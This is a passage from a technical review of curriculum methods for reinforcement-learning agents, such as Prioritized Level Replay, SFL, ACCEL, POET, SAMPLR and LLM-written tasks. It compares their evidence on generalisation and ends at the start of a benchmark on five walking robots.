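For each of Procgen's 16 games, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on 100 unseen levels, repeating this ten times. Compared with uniform sampling from the same 200 levels, PLR significantly raised the test return on 10 of the 16 games. With the uniform result set to 100 in each game, PLR averaged 128 across all 16. In BigFish, the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 points of the 28-point average gain, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. Adding PLR to UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the agent sees, raised that method's average from 130 to 176.

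"Prioritized Level Replay" chose β and ρ by comparing test returns, which inflates the result somewhat. It then used the same settings on Procgen's harder version, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps, and reported a 35% gain over uniform sampling.

All the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so this is the weakest of the four tests of generalisation. The gain is still useful because many agents fail even this test.

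It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from practising weak points. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, offer another explanation. Each level has its own pattern of returns, so a value function can make perfect predictions only if the agent's network recognises which level it is in. A network that recognises individual levels can also memorise what to do in each, which is useless on new levels. Very small prediction errors on a level are therefore a sign of memorising, and PLR plays such levels less. They measured how well the network's internal state identified the level. Across the Procgen games, better identification was correlated with a wider gap between training and test returns, and with smaller prediction errors. PLR also improved test returns much more than training returns,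 as expected if it reduces memorising.

Reduced memorising does not seem to fully explain PLR's advantage, because the advantage persists when the supply of levels is unlimited. Jiang and colleagues found that PLR still beat random sampling on two grid-world tasks where training could draw on every level the generator can make, though these results rest on only three runs each. On a harder task, PLR with 6,000 training levels did better than random sampling with access to all of the roughly 4 billion.

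### Training only on replayed levels

The original PLR also trains on the new levels it draws at random. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant, Robust PLR, which uses new levels only for scoring and updates the agent's policy only after replays. If half the episodes are replays, Robust PLR trains on only half the data it collects.

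The reason for discarding it is that random levels reward a different kind of policy. Most of them are ordinary, so an agent that trains on them gains by doing slightly better on ordinary levels, even at the cost of failing badly on a few rare ones. Suppose a share p of training comes from levels that maximise regret and the rest from random levels, and that returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium

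largest regret ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where R* is again the smallest achievable worst-case regret. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the extra term is 1, so the bound allows any regret at all. With p = 0.95, it is 0.1. If the agent trains only on replayed levels, the extra term disappears and PAIRED's minimax regret guarantee applies, with the same assumption that training reaches equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues also construct a case where the harm is real. With half the training on random levels, the agent ends up with a largest regret of almost 0.75, although 0.5 was achievable.

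The guarantee requires PLR to replay the levels with the highest regret, and the original score measures surprise instead. An agent that does much worse than it expected and one that does much better get equally high scores. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two estimates of regret:

- Positive value loss (PVL) uses the same sums of prediction errors but counts the negative ones as zero, so only better-than-expected results raise the score.
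- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction, averaged over the steps of the episode.

The agents trained on mazes with at most 25 walls and were tested on eight kinds of maze, most of them designed by people to be hard. After 250 million steps, the average return was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.5 for PLR and 0.6 for Robust PLR, which had made half as many updates as PLR. After 500 million steps, when Robust PLR had made as many updates as PLR had at 250 million, it reached 0.7. Robust PLR also beat PLR with half the updates in a car-racing game. This test was somewhat stronger, because the agents drove copies of 20 Formula One circuits that were too complex for the training generator to produce, though still made of bends and straights.

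Replay's advantage over random sampling depended on the maze generator. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 walls per maze, random mazes were complex enough that agents trained with domain randomisation or any of the replay methods solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps. Domain randomisation also did better than PAIRED when both were allowed 50 walls. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random baseline in the original PAIRED experiments was allowed only 25 walls, while PAIRED was allowed 50. Part of PAIRED's lead on the labyrinth and the maze may have come from this difference in wall limits.

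Robust PLR can replay only the levels that the generator happens to draw. Jiang and colleagues say it "cannot be expected to produce robust policies" for a setting that the generator's adjustable features do not match well enough.

### Scores that favour mastered levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that regret estimates fail even within the level space. Their main test was JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. They took an agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC scores did not correlate with learnability, p(1−p), where p is the success rate, and correlated only slightly with p itself. PVL scores correlated weakly with learnability but were so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as the useful ones.

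An invented example shows how MaxMC can go wrong. Reaching the goal earns 1, failing earns 0, and all three levels can be solved.

| Level | Success rate | Highest return so far | Predicted return | MaxMC score | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, but the prediction is too low | 100% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never solved | 0% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |

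An error in the value function makes the mastered level score almost as high as the half-solved one. The level with the most regret gets the lowest score, since the agent has never shown that a higher return is possible. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the main cause in JaxNav, where the robot sees so little of its surroundings that it can't judge how well it is doing.

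As a result, agents already solved the levels that PLR and ACCEL stored during training 84% to 97% of the time on average. The stored levels' average learnability was between 0.01 and 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. The random levels that Rutherford and colleagues drew for their own method, before selecting any, also averaged 0.01, so by this measure the stored levels were hardly more useful for training than random ones.

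### Sampling for Learnability

In Sampling for Learnability (SFL), Rutherford and colleagues score each level directly by p(1−p), where p is the probability that the agent solves it. They interpret p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1−p as the room for improvement. The score is also the variance of a result that is 1 when the agent solves the level and 0 when it fails, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. A level that the agent solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0.

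With the default settings, SFL repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and let the agent play them without training.
2. Work out the success rate and learnability of each level.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 50 rounds, taking half the levels from this store and half at random.

The extra play adds little time if the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. In the maze experiments, it took about 2 of the 38 seconds in each cycle of training and testing. It would take much longer in a slow simulator.

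Rutherford and colleagues tested robustness by measuring each agent's success rate on its own worst levels. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, had the agent play each one ten times, and selected the worst few per cent. The agent then played those levels again, and only the new attempts counted towards its score. Statisticians call this kind of measure the conditional value at risk.

The new attempts are necessary because an agent can do badly on some levels by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds half the time on every level and plays each level four times. It will fail all four attempts on about 6% of the levels and succeed once on another 25%. The worst quarter of the levels will therefore show a success rate of 0.19, although the true rate is 0.5.

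This measure is closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed test set is, because each agent faces levels chosen based on its own failures. It is still a mild attack, because the levels are drawn at random from the training generator, and a weakness that appears in one level in a million will usually be missing from the 10,000 drawn.

In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels. SFL also did better than them on the worst levels in standard mazes, although most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people. SFL beat domain randomisation and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. With four robots moving at once, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation, while SFL beat all three.

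### True regret works when it can be computed

These failures could mean that regret is the wrong target or that it is poorly estimated. To find out which, Rutherford and colleagues tested a version of SFL, called Perfect Regret, that scores levels by 1−p and samples only solvable ones. The best possible success rate on such levels is 1, so 1−p is close to the true regret. In single-robot navigation, Perfect Regret was the only method that matched SFL both on the worst levels and on a hand-designed set. The problem was therefore the estimates, at least in this environment. Replacing MaxMC with learnability also improved PLR and ACCEL.

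Perfect Regret is impractical because it requires knowing in advance which levels can be solved. When it sampled from all levels, it performed badly because an impossible level has p = 0 and gets the highest score.

Treating all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than SFL but still beat PLR and ACCEL in navigation, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves, and the exact formula matters less. A score close to true regret, which also gave zero to levels the agent never solved, did as well as learnability in navigation but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

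### Levels that the agent has never solved

Later work has also used learnability, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Learnability requires a clear success or failure on each level, though Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance of the return could replace it in other tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues compared learnability with PVL on five simulated walking robots, using the same replay method for both. Success rates on random terrain differed by less than three percentage points on every robot.

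A more serious limit is that a level the agent never solves has a learnability of zero. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this neglects conditions that are difficult but still feasible. If the agent has never opened a locked door, every maze that requires opening one scores zero, just as an unsolvable maze does. SFL will select these locked-door mazes only after the agent has solved a few by luck or through practice on easier mazes.

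*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested mazes of this kind. The generator could place a key and a locked door, but in most random mazes the agent could reach the goal without them. On test mazes that required the key, SFL did poorly, and PLR with PVL or MaxMC did extremely poorly. PLR did much better with a new regret estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage, which looks for points in a run where the agent moved from a good position to a worse one. If the agent's predicted return reaches 0.9 near the goal and falls to 0.2 after it wanders off, its regret is at least 0.7, provided the predictions are right. With larger training mazes, however, random draws produced useful levels less often, and all the replay methods did worse than a trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it.

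The new estimate is also zero for any level the agent has never solved, to avoid rewarding impossible ones. *TRACED* (2025) instead adds a term to PVL for errors in predicting what happens next in the environment. This reduces one source of error in the regret estimate, but it does not show whether an unsolved level can be solved.

PAIRED has the same difficulty when both of its agents fail. Without an independent check on whether a level can be solved, the agent's results don't show whether an unsolved level is impossible or just beyond its current skill. Skipping all unsolved levels misses some of the agent's worst weaknesses, while always sampling them wastes training on impossible ones. A curriculum can also miss a threat that its generator can produce, as happened with the locked-door mazes, which were already in the level space.

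### When the curriculum changes the odds

A curriculum can also choose useful levels and still teach the wrong behaviour, because it changes how often things happen, and the best behaviour sometimes depends on the real frequencies. For example, a self-driving car cannot see black ice, so its best speed depends on how common ice is. If its training overrepresents icy roads, the car may learn to drive too slowly in fair weather.

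Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work through a simple case. An agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and must then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and nothing shows which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In reality, the apple is correct 70% of the time:

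- always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average
- always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average

The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time. Suppose a curriculum raises the share of apple levels to 80%. In training, choosing the apple then earns an average of 2.4 and choosing the banana earns 2.0, so the agent learns to choose the apple. In the real distribution, the agent then earns 2.1 on average, when choosing the banana would have earned 3.0.

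A curriculum that maximises regret will shift the odds of apple and banana levels. While the agent chooses bananas, all its regret is on apple levels, so the curriculum supplies more of those until the agent switches to apples. Then all its regret is on banana levels. Even if the odds settled, the agent would not earn the most it could. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses the apple 3 times in 13, which makes the regret equal on both kinds of level, and it earns about 2.8 on average.

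Robust PLR did worst in the experiment. Domain randomisation kept the true odds, but its agent rarely got through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. The best method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at the true 70:30 odds. Changing the odds of a fact does harm only if that fact is still hidden when the agent has to act. If the agent can see which fruit is correct, it can choose correctly however often each fruit is the correct one.

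Naive grounding works less well for black ice, because the car needs practice on ice, and true odds make ice rare. The researchers' correction, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but changes what the car learns from each step:

1. The curriculum picks a track, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state.
3. The second simulator redraws the hidden ice at its true odds, given everything the car has experienced so far.
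4. The car's action runs in the second simulator, and the training update uses the reward and next state from there.

The car therefore gets into the skids and awkward positions that icy tracks cause, but it learns how its actions would turn out on average in the real world. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the resulting policy is the best for the true odds, even in rare situations.

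The test used Formula One circuits, with ten training runs per method. Under the true odds, about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table gives the average returns.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

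SAMPLR kept its performance under the true odds and did much better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR did worst throughout because it trained the car on less ice than random sampling did, the opposite of the problem in the self-driving example. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so the car could lose more return there, and those tracks received higher regret scores. A correction based on the assumption that a weakness-driven curriculum overrepresents the dangerous condition would have gone in the wrong direction.

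SAMPLR requires the true frequencies and a simulator that can be reset to any state. The frequencies are known for dice or cards and can be estimated from records for road ice. An attacker's choices have no fixed frequency, because the attacker can change them once the defence is in place.

Garcin and colleagues describe a related distortion that can occur when a generator makes levels that don't belong to the task. In their example, a trail of pale green tiles leads to the goal, and a good agent learns to follow it. If the trail doesn't lead to the goal in many generated levels, the agent has less reason to follow it. They found that methods which generate new levels reduced memorising but shifted training so far from the intended task that agents did worse on it. Their method generates levels that resemble a set of examples from the task, and agents trained with it achieved 1.25 times the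 return of the next best method on unseen levels.

Keeping close to examples is a problem if the examples leave something out. SAMPLR's correction has the same limit, since it assumes that every real-world condition has some chance of appearing in training.

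## Open-ended training: generating tasks beyond a fixed list

PAIRED and PLR can train an agent only on levels from a space that a designer fixed in advance. Researchers in the field of open-endedness want to remove this limit by writing programs that keep inventing tasks, as evolution keeps producing new species. A curriculum built on such a program might train an agent on weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

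### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as mazes or successive versions of an agent, and the observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

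- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence makes a given artifact easier to predict.

This learnability is a property of the whole sequence and is unrelated to the score p(1−p). Hughes and colleagues illustrate the novelty and learnability conditions with a television. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer knows the distribution of the static, later images are no harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

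A generator with fixed parameters also fails on novelty eventually, though it may take a very long time. PAIRED's generator, which places up to 50 walls on 13 × 13 free tiles, can build more than 10⁴⁰ mazes, but the number is finite. For an observer who has seen the first t mazes, one of the later mazes must be the hardest to predict, and nothing harder can follow it. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time limit.

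Even endless novelty would not guarantee coverage. A program that built ever larger mazes out of walls might surprise an observer forever without ever building a door. Coverage depends more on how a program gets its new tasks. It can resample a fixed space by drawing or editing levels made from the same features. It can combine parts the designer supplied, such as keys, doors and instructions, in ways nobody listed. Or it can add new kinds of task, for example by writing the code for a door when none existed.

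### ACCEL: editing the levels an agent finds hard

PLR relies on random draws to produce useful levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which builds on useful levels it has already found. ACCEL follows Robust PLR but edits each level after replaying it. In mazes, it usually starts from empty rooms and makes a few random edits at a time, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without training, and ACCEL adds it to the stored levels if its estimated regret is high.

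The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so the neighbours of a hard level are often hard too. Levels that the agent masters drop out of the store, and the accumulated edits produce complicated mazes.

On twelve kinds of test maze, ACCEL's agents succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 71% for Robust PLR and 62% for domain randomisation. They had trained on 15 × 15 grids, but they also solved 53% of random 51 × 51 mazes, compared with 25% for Robust PLR. On 101 × 101 mazes, the figures fell to 8% and 4%. The gain seems to come from editing. In shorter training runs, average success fell from 79% to 58% when Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones. However, all these test mazes are again new arrangements of walls and corridors.

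### POET: terrains and robots in pairs

ACCEL borrows the idea of editing from evolutionary methods such as POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) described in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET trains simulated two-legged robots to cross obstacle courses. It keeps up to 20 terrains at a time, each paired with its own agent, and starts from a single flat one. It then does three things over and over:

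1. Mutation: once an agent scores at least 200 on its terrain, POET can make altered copies of the terrain, for example with higher stumps. It keeps only copies on which the agent scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither hopeless nor trivial, and gives priority to the most novel.
2. Training: each agent practises on its own terrain.
3. Transfer: POET tries out agents on each other's terrains. If an agent from another terrain does better than the local one, a copy of it takes over.

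A terrain counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took three hard terrains that POET had solved and trained new agents directly on each. The best scores from five attempts per terrain were 18, 40 and 14. A robot loses 100 points if it falls, and these agents had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle. Wang and colleagues also tried a curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen terrain, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones.

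Transfer was essential to POET's success. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy placed on a terrain with small stumps learned to stand and jump over them. POET then moved the standing agent back to flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The shuffling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of practice. With transfer switched off, POET solved no terrain in the hardest class.

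This is evidence for the general-skill hypothesis, since practice with stumps improved walking where there were none. However, Wang and colleagues trained and evaluated the agents on terrains from the same generator, so the results don't show how the robots would cope with a different kind of obstacle. POET describes a terrain by stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. Mutation changes the values of these parameters but adds no new parameters, so POET resamples a fixed space despite its name. Hughes and colleagues expect it to run out of novelty once its agents can solve every terrain that these parameters allow. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the paper on its successor, describes the original as still having difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

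### How ACCEL compares with POET

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with POET's published results rather than running POET again, because one run had taken about ten days on 256 processor cores. They trained ACCEL ten times on terrains with stumps, gaps and rough ground. They used POET's definition of an "extremely challenging" terrain, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

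ACCEL trains a single agent and gives no bonus for novelty, yet the share of extremely challenging terrains in its store grew during training. ACCEL stores terrains with high estimated regret, so the agent had not necessarily mastered them. The researchers also tested the agents on six extremely challenging terrain types that POET had solved. Average success was 12% on one type and between 0% and 3% on the other five. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts.

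The comparison is uneven because POET's agents each had to solve one fixed version of one terrain, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random version on every attempt. Nobody tested POET's specialists on new versions, where they might have done badly too. ACCEL used far fewer simulation steps than POET, though the paper gives the figure as under 0.5% of POET's in one place and under 0.05% in another.

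The same experiment also tested agents on stairs, which the training generator in these runs could not produce. The table gives success rates, with results for Robust PLR and for ALP-GMM, an older curriculum that follows the agent's learning progress.

| Test terrain | Present in training | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Yes | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | Yes | 20% | 58% | 61% |
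| Rough ground | Yes | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Extremely challenging mixtures | Yes | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Stairs | No | 2% | 1% | 12% |

The gain extended to stairs, which ACCEL's agents crossed six times as often as Robust PLR's. They still failed 88% of the time, and they did far better on each of the single obstacles they had practised. Part of the failure may be because stairs are hard even with practice. In a separate experiment that included stairs in training, ACCEL's average return was 92 on the stairs test, against 249 on rough ground. The two experiments used different measures and lengths of training, so they can't be used to work out how much of the 88% failure rate comes from lack of practice. Stairs are also fairly similar to stumps, since both require the robot to lift its feet over an edge, so a slippery floor or a moving platform would be a harder test of transfer.

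### Combining known parts

A generator can produce a much larger space of training problems by varying the task as well as the level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ATLAS. Its levels are grids of rooms containing keys, balls, squares and doors. Its tasks are instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The program represents each task as a diagram of the stages the agent has to pass through. ATLAS applies Robust PLR or ACCEL to pairs of a task and a level, and its version of ACCEL edits both.

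Only 2.7% of the random pairs in this experiment were solvable, because a level may not contain what its task requires. Domain randomisation learned almost nothing from them, while the regret-based methods gradually filled their stores with solvable pairs and did far better. The researchers then restricted each task to objects present in its level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Domain randomisation now matched the other methods, at about 92% on the test problems, because the curriculum's advantage had come from filtering out impossible tasks.

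For the main test, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed 150 problems by hand. Some require planning that the instruction does not mention, such as carrying keys to get through locked doors on the way to the goal. These problems are demanding, but they test new combinations of the same objects and commands used in training. An agent could do well on all of them and still be unable to handle an object that the generator lacks.

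The best-known experiment of this kind is much larger. In 2023, Bauer and colleagues trained an agent called AdA in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Each variant combines a landscape with a game, and the training favours variants with the most learning potential. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA learned to handle a growing range of held-out environments, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. A larger agent and more training tasks both widened the range.

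After about a month of training, however, the agent's new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and size of the agent's network, and call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about one month. The figure of 25 billion is therefore a poor measure of breadth, because it comes from multiplying landscapes by games, and all the resulting tasks depend on the objects and rules that XLand2 supports. Success on held-out variants is evidence that the agent can transfer to new combinations of these objects and rules, but not that it can transfer to a mechanic XLand2 cannot simulate.

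### Letting a language model write the tasks

To add new kinds of task, a program needs a way of describing them that is not a fixed set of parameters. Computer code is the obvious candidate, since it can express any task that a computer can simulate. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the code. Their system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, and works as follows:

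1. The language model reads several similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in plain English. The prompt asks for a task that is both learnable and interesting.
2. The model turns the description into a program for a physics simulator, including the scene, the reward and a check for success. If the program crashes, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. A second prompt compares the task with its nearest relatives in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
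4. An agent trains on the task, starting from an agent that has already learned a similar one.
5. If the agent fails, the model can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles. The task ends up in the archive as a success or a failure.

The archive began with three descriptions, none of which involved moving objects. In a run of 200 rounds without training, the model wrote tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Nobody had given the system a setting for levers, which POET's mutations would have needed. In a shorter run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6.

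Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the physics simulator still limits which tasks can be generated, and suggest that future versions could modify the simulator or write a new one. Weakness is also harder to measure when every task is new, because the code that checks for success is generated too. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the check 72.7% of the time. In some of the other cases, the archive may list a task as learned when it is really a weakness.

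OMNI-EPIC shows that a generator can create tasks beyond its starting list. But each agent specialises in one task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether the training transfers to others. We therefore don't know whether agents trained on the generated tasks would be any better at a task the generator had not written.

### Who decides what is interesting?

A program that can write any task can also write endless pointless ones. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, which an agent could keep learning forever. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and argues that such models have learned from their training text what people find interesting. In its experiments, using this judge worked better than sampling tasks uniformly or choosing them by learning progress alone.

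The judge separates new tasks from mere variations using distinctions it learned from human writing. These distinctions work like a taxonomy, but nobody can inspect them or count what is missing, as they could with a written list. A task that people seldom write about may never come up. A task may also look like a dull variation and still expose a real weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that some of their maze agents did well on average but failed when the cheese was at particular positions. A judge that discards near-duplicates could discard the very levels that expose such failures.

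The judge is also difficult to evaluate. Faldor and colleagues found that removing the judge or the archive made the tasks significantly less diverse. They measured diversity by placing every task on a two-dimensional map and counting the cells each method filled. The edges of the map depended on the tasks the methods produced, so the count cannot reveal a region that every method missed. Their other measure counts tasks that are new, learnable and interesting. A language model again judges which are interesting, so a blind spot shared by the two judges would not lower the score.

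### Dreaming in Code: writing levels for one game

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully use generated code more narrowly. Their method, DiCode, prepares one agent for one game, Craftax, in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters on increasingly dangerous floors. The agent always spends 20% of its training on the real game and the rest on levels that a language model writes based on the agent's success rate on each of the game's achievements.

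The model writes a new level by changing one that the agent can solve at least half the time. It can give the player better equipment, move resources closer or weaken the monsters, and later remove this help. Reaching the level's goal earns a large bonus. Without the bonus, the agent collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, so its failures did not show whether a level was too hard or the agent was just not pursuing the goal.

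After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.6 on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. The best of the other methods, which included PLR, SFL and domain randomisation, reached 41.6. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which agents trained with the other methods never did.

The comparison methods could vary only the terrain, so DiCode had a wider level space as well as a different way of choosing from it. Experiments with parts of the method removed help to separate the two:

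| Version of DiCode | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Model sets goals but cannot change the world or rules | 42.8 |
| Model sees neither the agent's results nor earlier levels | 41.1 |

The wider space did not help without information about the agent, and that information helped little when the model could only set goals. Targeting mattered most for the skills that were hardest to reach. Choosing parent levels at random lowered performance by only two points on average, but it cut success against gnome warriors from 15% to under 1%.

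These results are good evidence that measuring weakness can guide a language model, but the experiment was a weak test of generalisation. The unseen worlds came from the same game that had supplied a fifth of the training, so they were new examples of a familiar task. Mitsides and colleagues did not test the agents in another game. DiCode also depends on a fixed list of Craftax achievements. Each level's goal is a combination of them, and the language model learns about the agent's weaknesses from its success rates on them. Mitsides and colleagues add that the fixed game engine prevents the language model from inventing entirely new mechanics.

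### Does novelty improve transfer?

Regret identifies levels where an agent could do better, but many of these levels may be nearly identical. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list this among the known problems with regret and mention a proposal by Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2024) to score levels by their novelty instead. They suspect that training with any score could get stuck, as training with regret does when an agent has to guess at a fork.

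A small experiment with ACCEL suggests that variety among training levels matters. In a grid with deadly lava tiles, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a store of 4,000 levels with a store of 10,000 that also received fresh random levels. In the smaller store, more of the highest-regret levels descended from the same ten starting levels, and agents trained on it did worse in tests. The researchers changed the store's size and the supply of fresh levels together, so variety may not be the whole explanation. The test levels also had ten lava tiles, well within the generator's range of 0 to 20.

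None of the experiments with ACCEL, POET, ATLAS, OMNI-EPIC or DiCode compares novelty with regret on features that the generator could not make. A novelty score that only ranks levels from a fixed generator would not help with such features.

Adding more kinds of environment does not reliably help either. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments for agents that work from images and text. With total computation fixed, performance rose and fell as they added more types of environment. Different environments can pull training in conflicting directions. Models trained on one environment each averaged 48.4, while a single model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2. When they replaced the images with text descriptions, the gap shrank to about one point.

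Zhu and colleagues therefore selected environments by the skills they require. They had a language model label the steps in recorded attempts, which produced a list of 72 core abilities, and then chose 30 environments that together covered all 72. Training on these 30 could beat training on all 200. But the list came from behaviour in the original 200 environments, so it could not include an ability that none of them required.

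## Fourteen curricula tested on five walking robots

Most of the experiments so far compared one new curriculum with a few older ones, and the new one can do better for reasons unrelated to targeting weaknesses. ACCEL, for instance, starts from nearly empty levels, so its agents get an easier start than agents trained on random levels. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues tried to separate such advantages from the effect of targeting weaknesses. They ran fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, kept everything else the same, and added controls that train on easy levels without measuring the robot's weaknesses.

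### The terrain and the learner

A level is a patch of ground around a flat starting area. Eight numbers describe each level, and all lengths scale with the robot's size.

| Feature | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Rough ground | Bumps up to 10 cm, with a wavelength of 20 to 100 cm |
| Slope | From 20° downhill to 18° uphill |
| Stairs | From 8 cm down to 5 cm up per step, 15 to 60 cm wide |
| Gaps | Up to 6 cm wide |
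| Blocks | Up to 6 cm high, 15 to 60 cm across |

The researchers make a random level by drawing all eight numbers at once, so it usually mixes every feature. To make an easier version, they multiply the heights, slopes and gap widths by a difficulty d between 0 and 1. At d = 0.25, a level with a 12° slope and 4 cm steps becomes one with a 3° slope and 1 cm steps. The robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and finishes at least one metre from where it started, with that distance scaled to the robot's size.

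Every curriculum uses the same algorithm to train the same neural network, which controls the robot without seeing the ground. Training lasts 300 million simulation steps for W01-TEK, a robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, and 1 billion for Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Steps used to score levels count towards this total, so the replay methods train on about a fifth to a quarter less data. The steps of PAIRED's second agent do not count, so PAIRED simulates twice as many steps. The benchmark contains five training runs for each curriculum on each robot, or 350 in total.

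### The curricula and their controls

Three of the fourteen curricula do not depend on the robot's performance. Uniform random training, the usual domain randomisation, draws levels at full difficulty. Easy random training scales every level down to d = 0.1, and mixed random training gives each level its own random difficulty.

A fourth, the terrain curriculum, is a hand-designed method that many robotics groups use. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues modelled it on video games in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A robot that walks off the edge of its terrain moves up to a harder version, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down. A robot that completes the hardest version goes to a random one, so that it keeps its earlier skills. Gilewicz and colleagues' adaptation uses the same 256 random levels for the whole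 run, each in eleven versions from flat to full difficulty. A group of 32 simulated robots practises on each level and moves up to a harder version when at least half of them succeed.

The terrain curriculum therefore responds to the robot's weaknesses, but every level gets the same amount of practice. If the robot does badly on a level, it gets an easier version of that level instead of more practice.

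The other ten are Robust PLR, a version of Robust PLR that scores levels by learnability, and four versions each of ACCEL and PAIRED. The learnability version is labelled SFL, but it doesn't rebuild its store of levels as the original SFL does. ACCEL gets its new levels from the same generator as easy random training, and its edits can then make them harder.

### No curriculum leads everywhere

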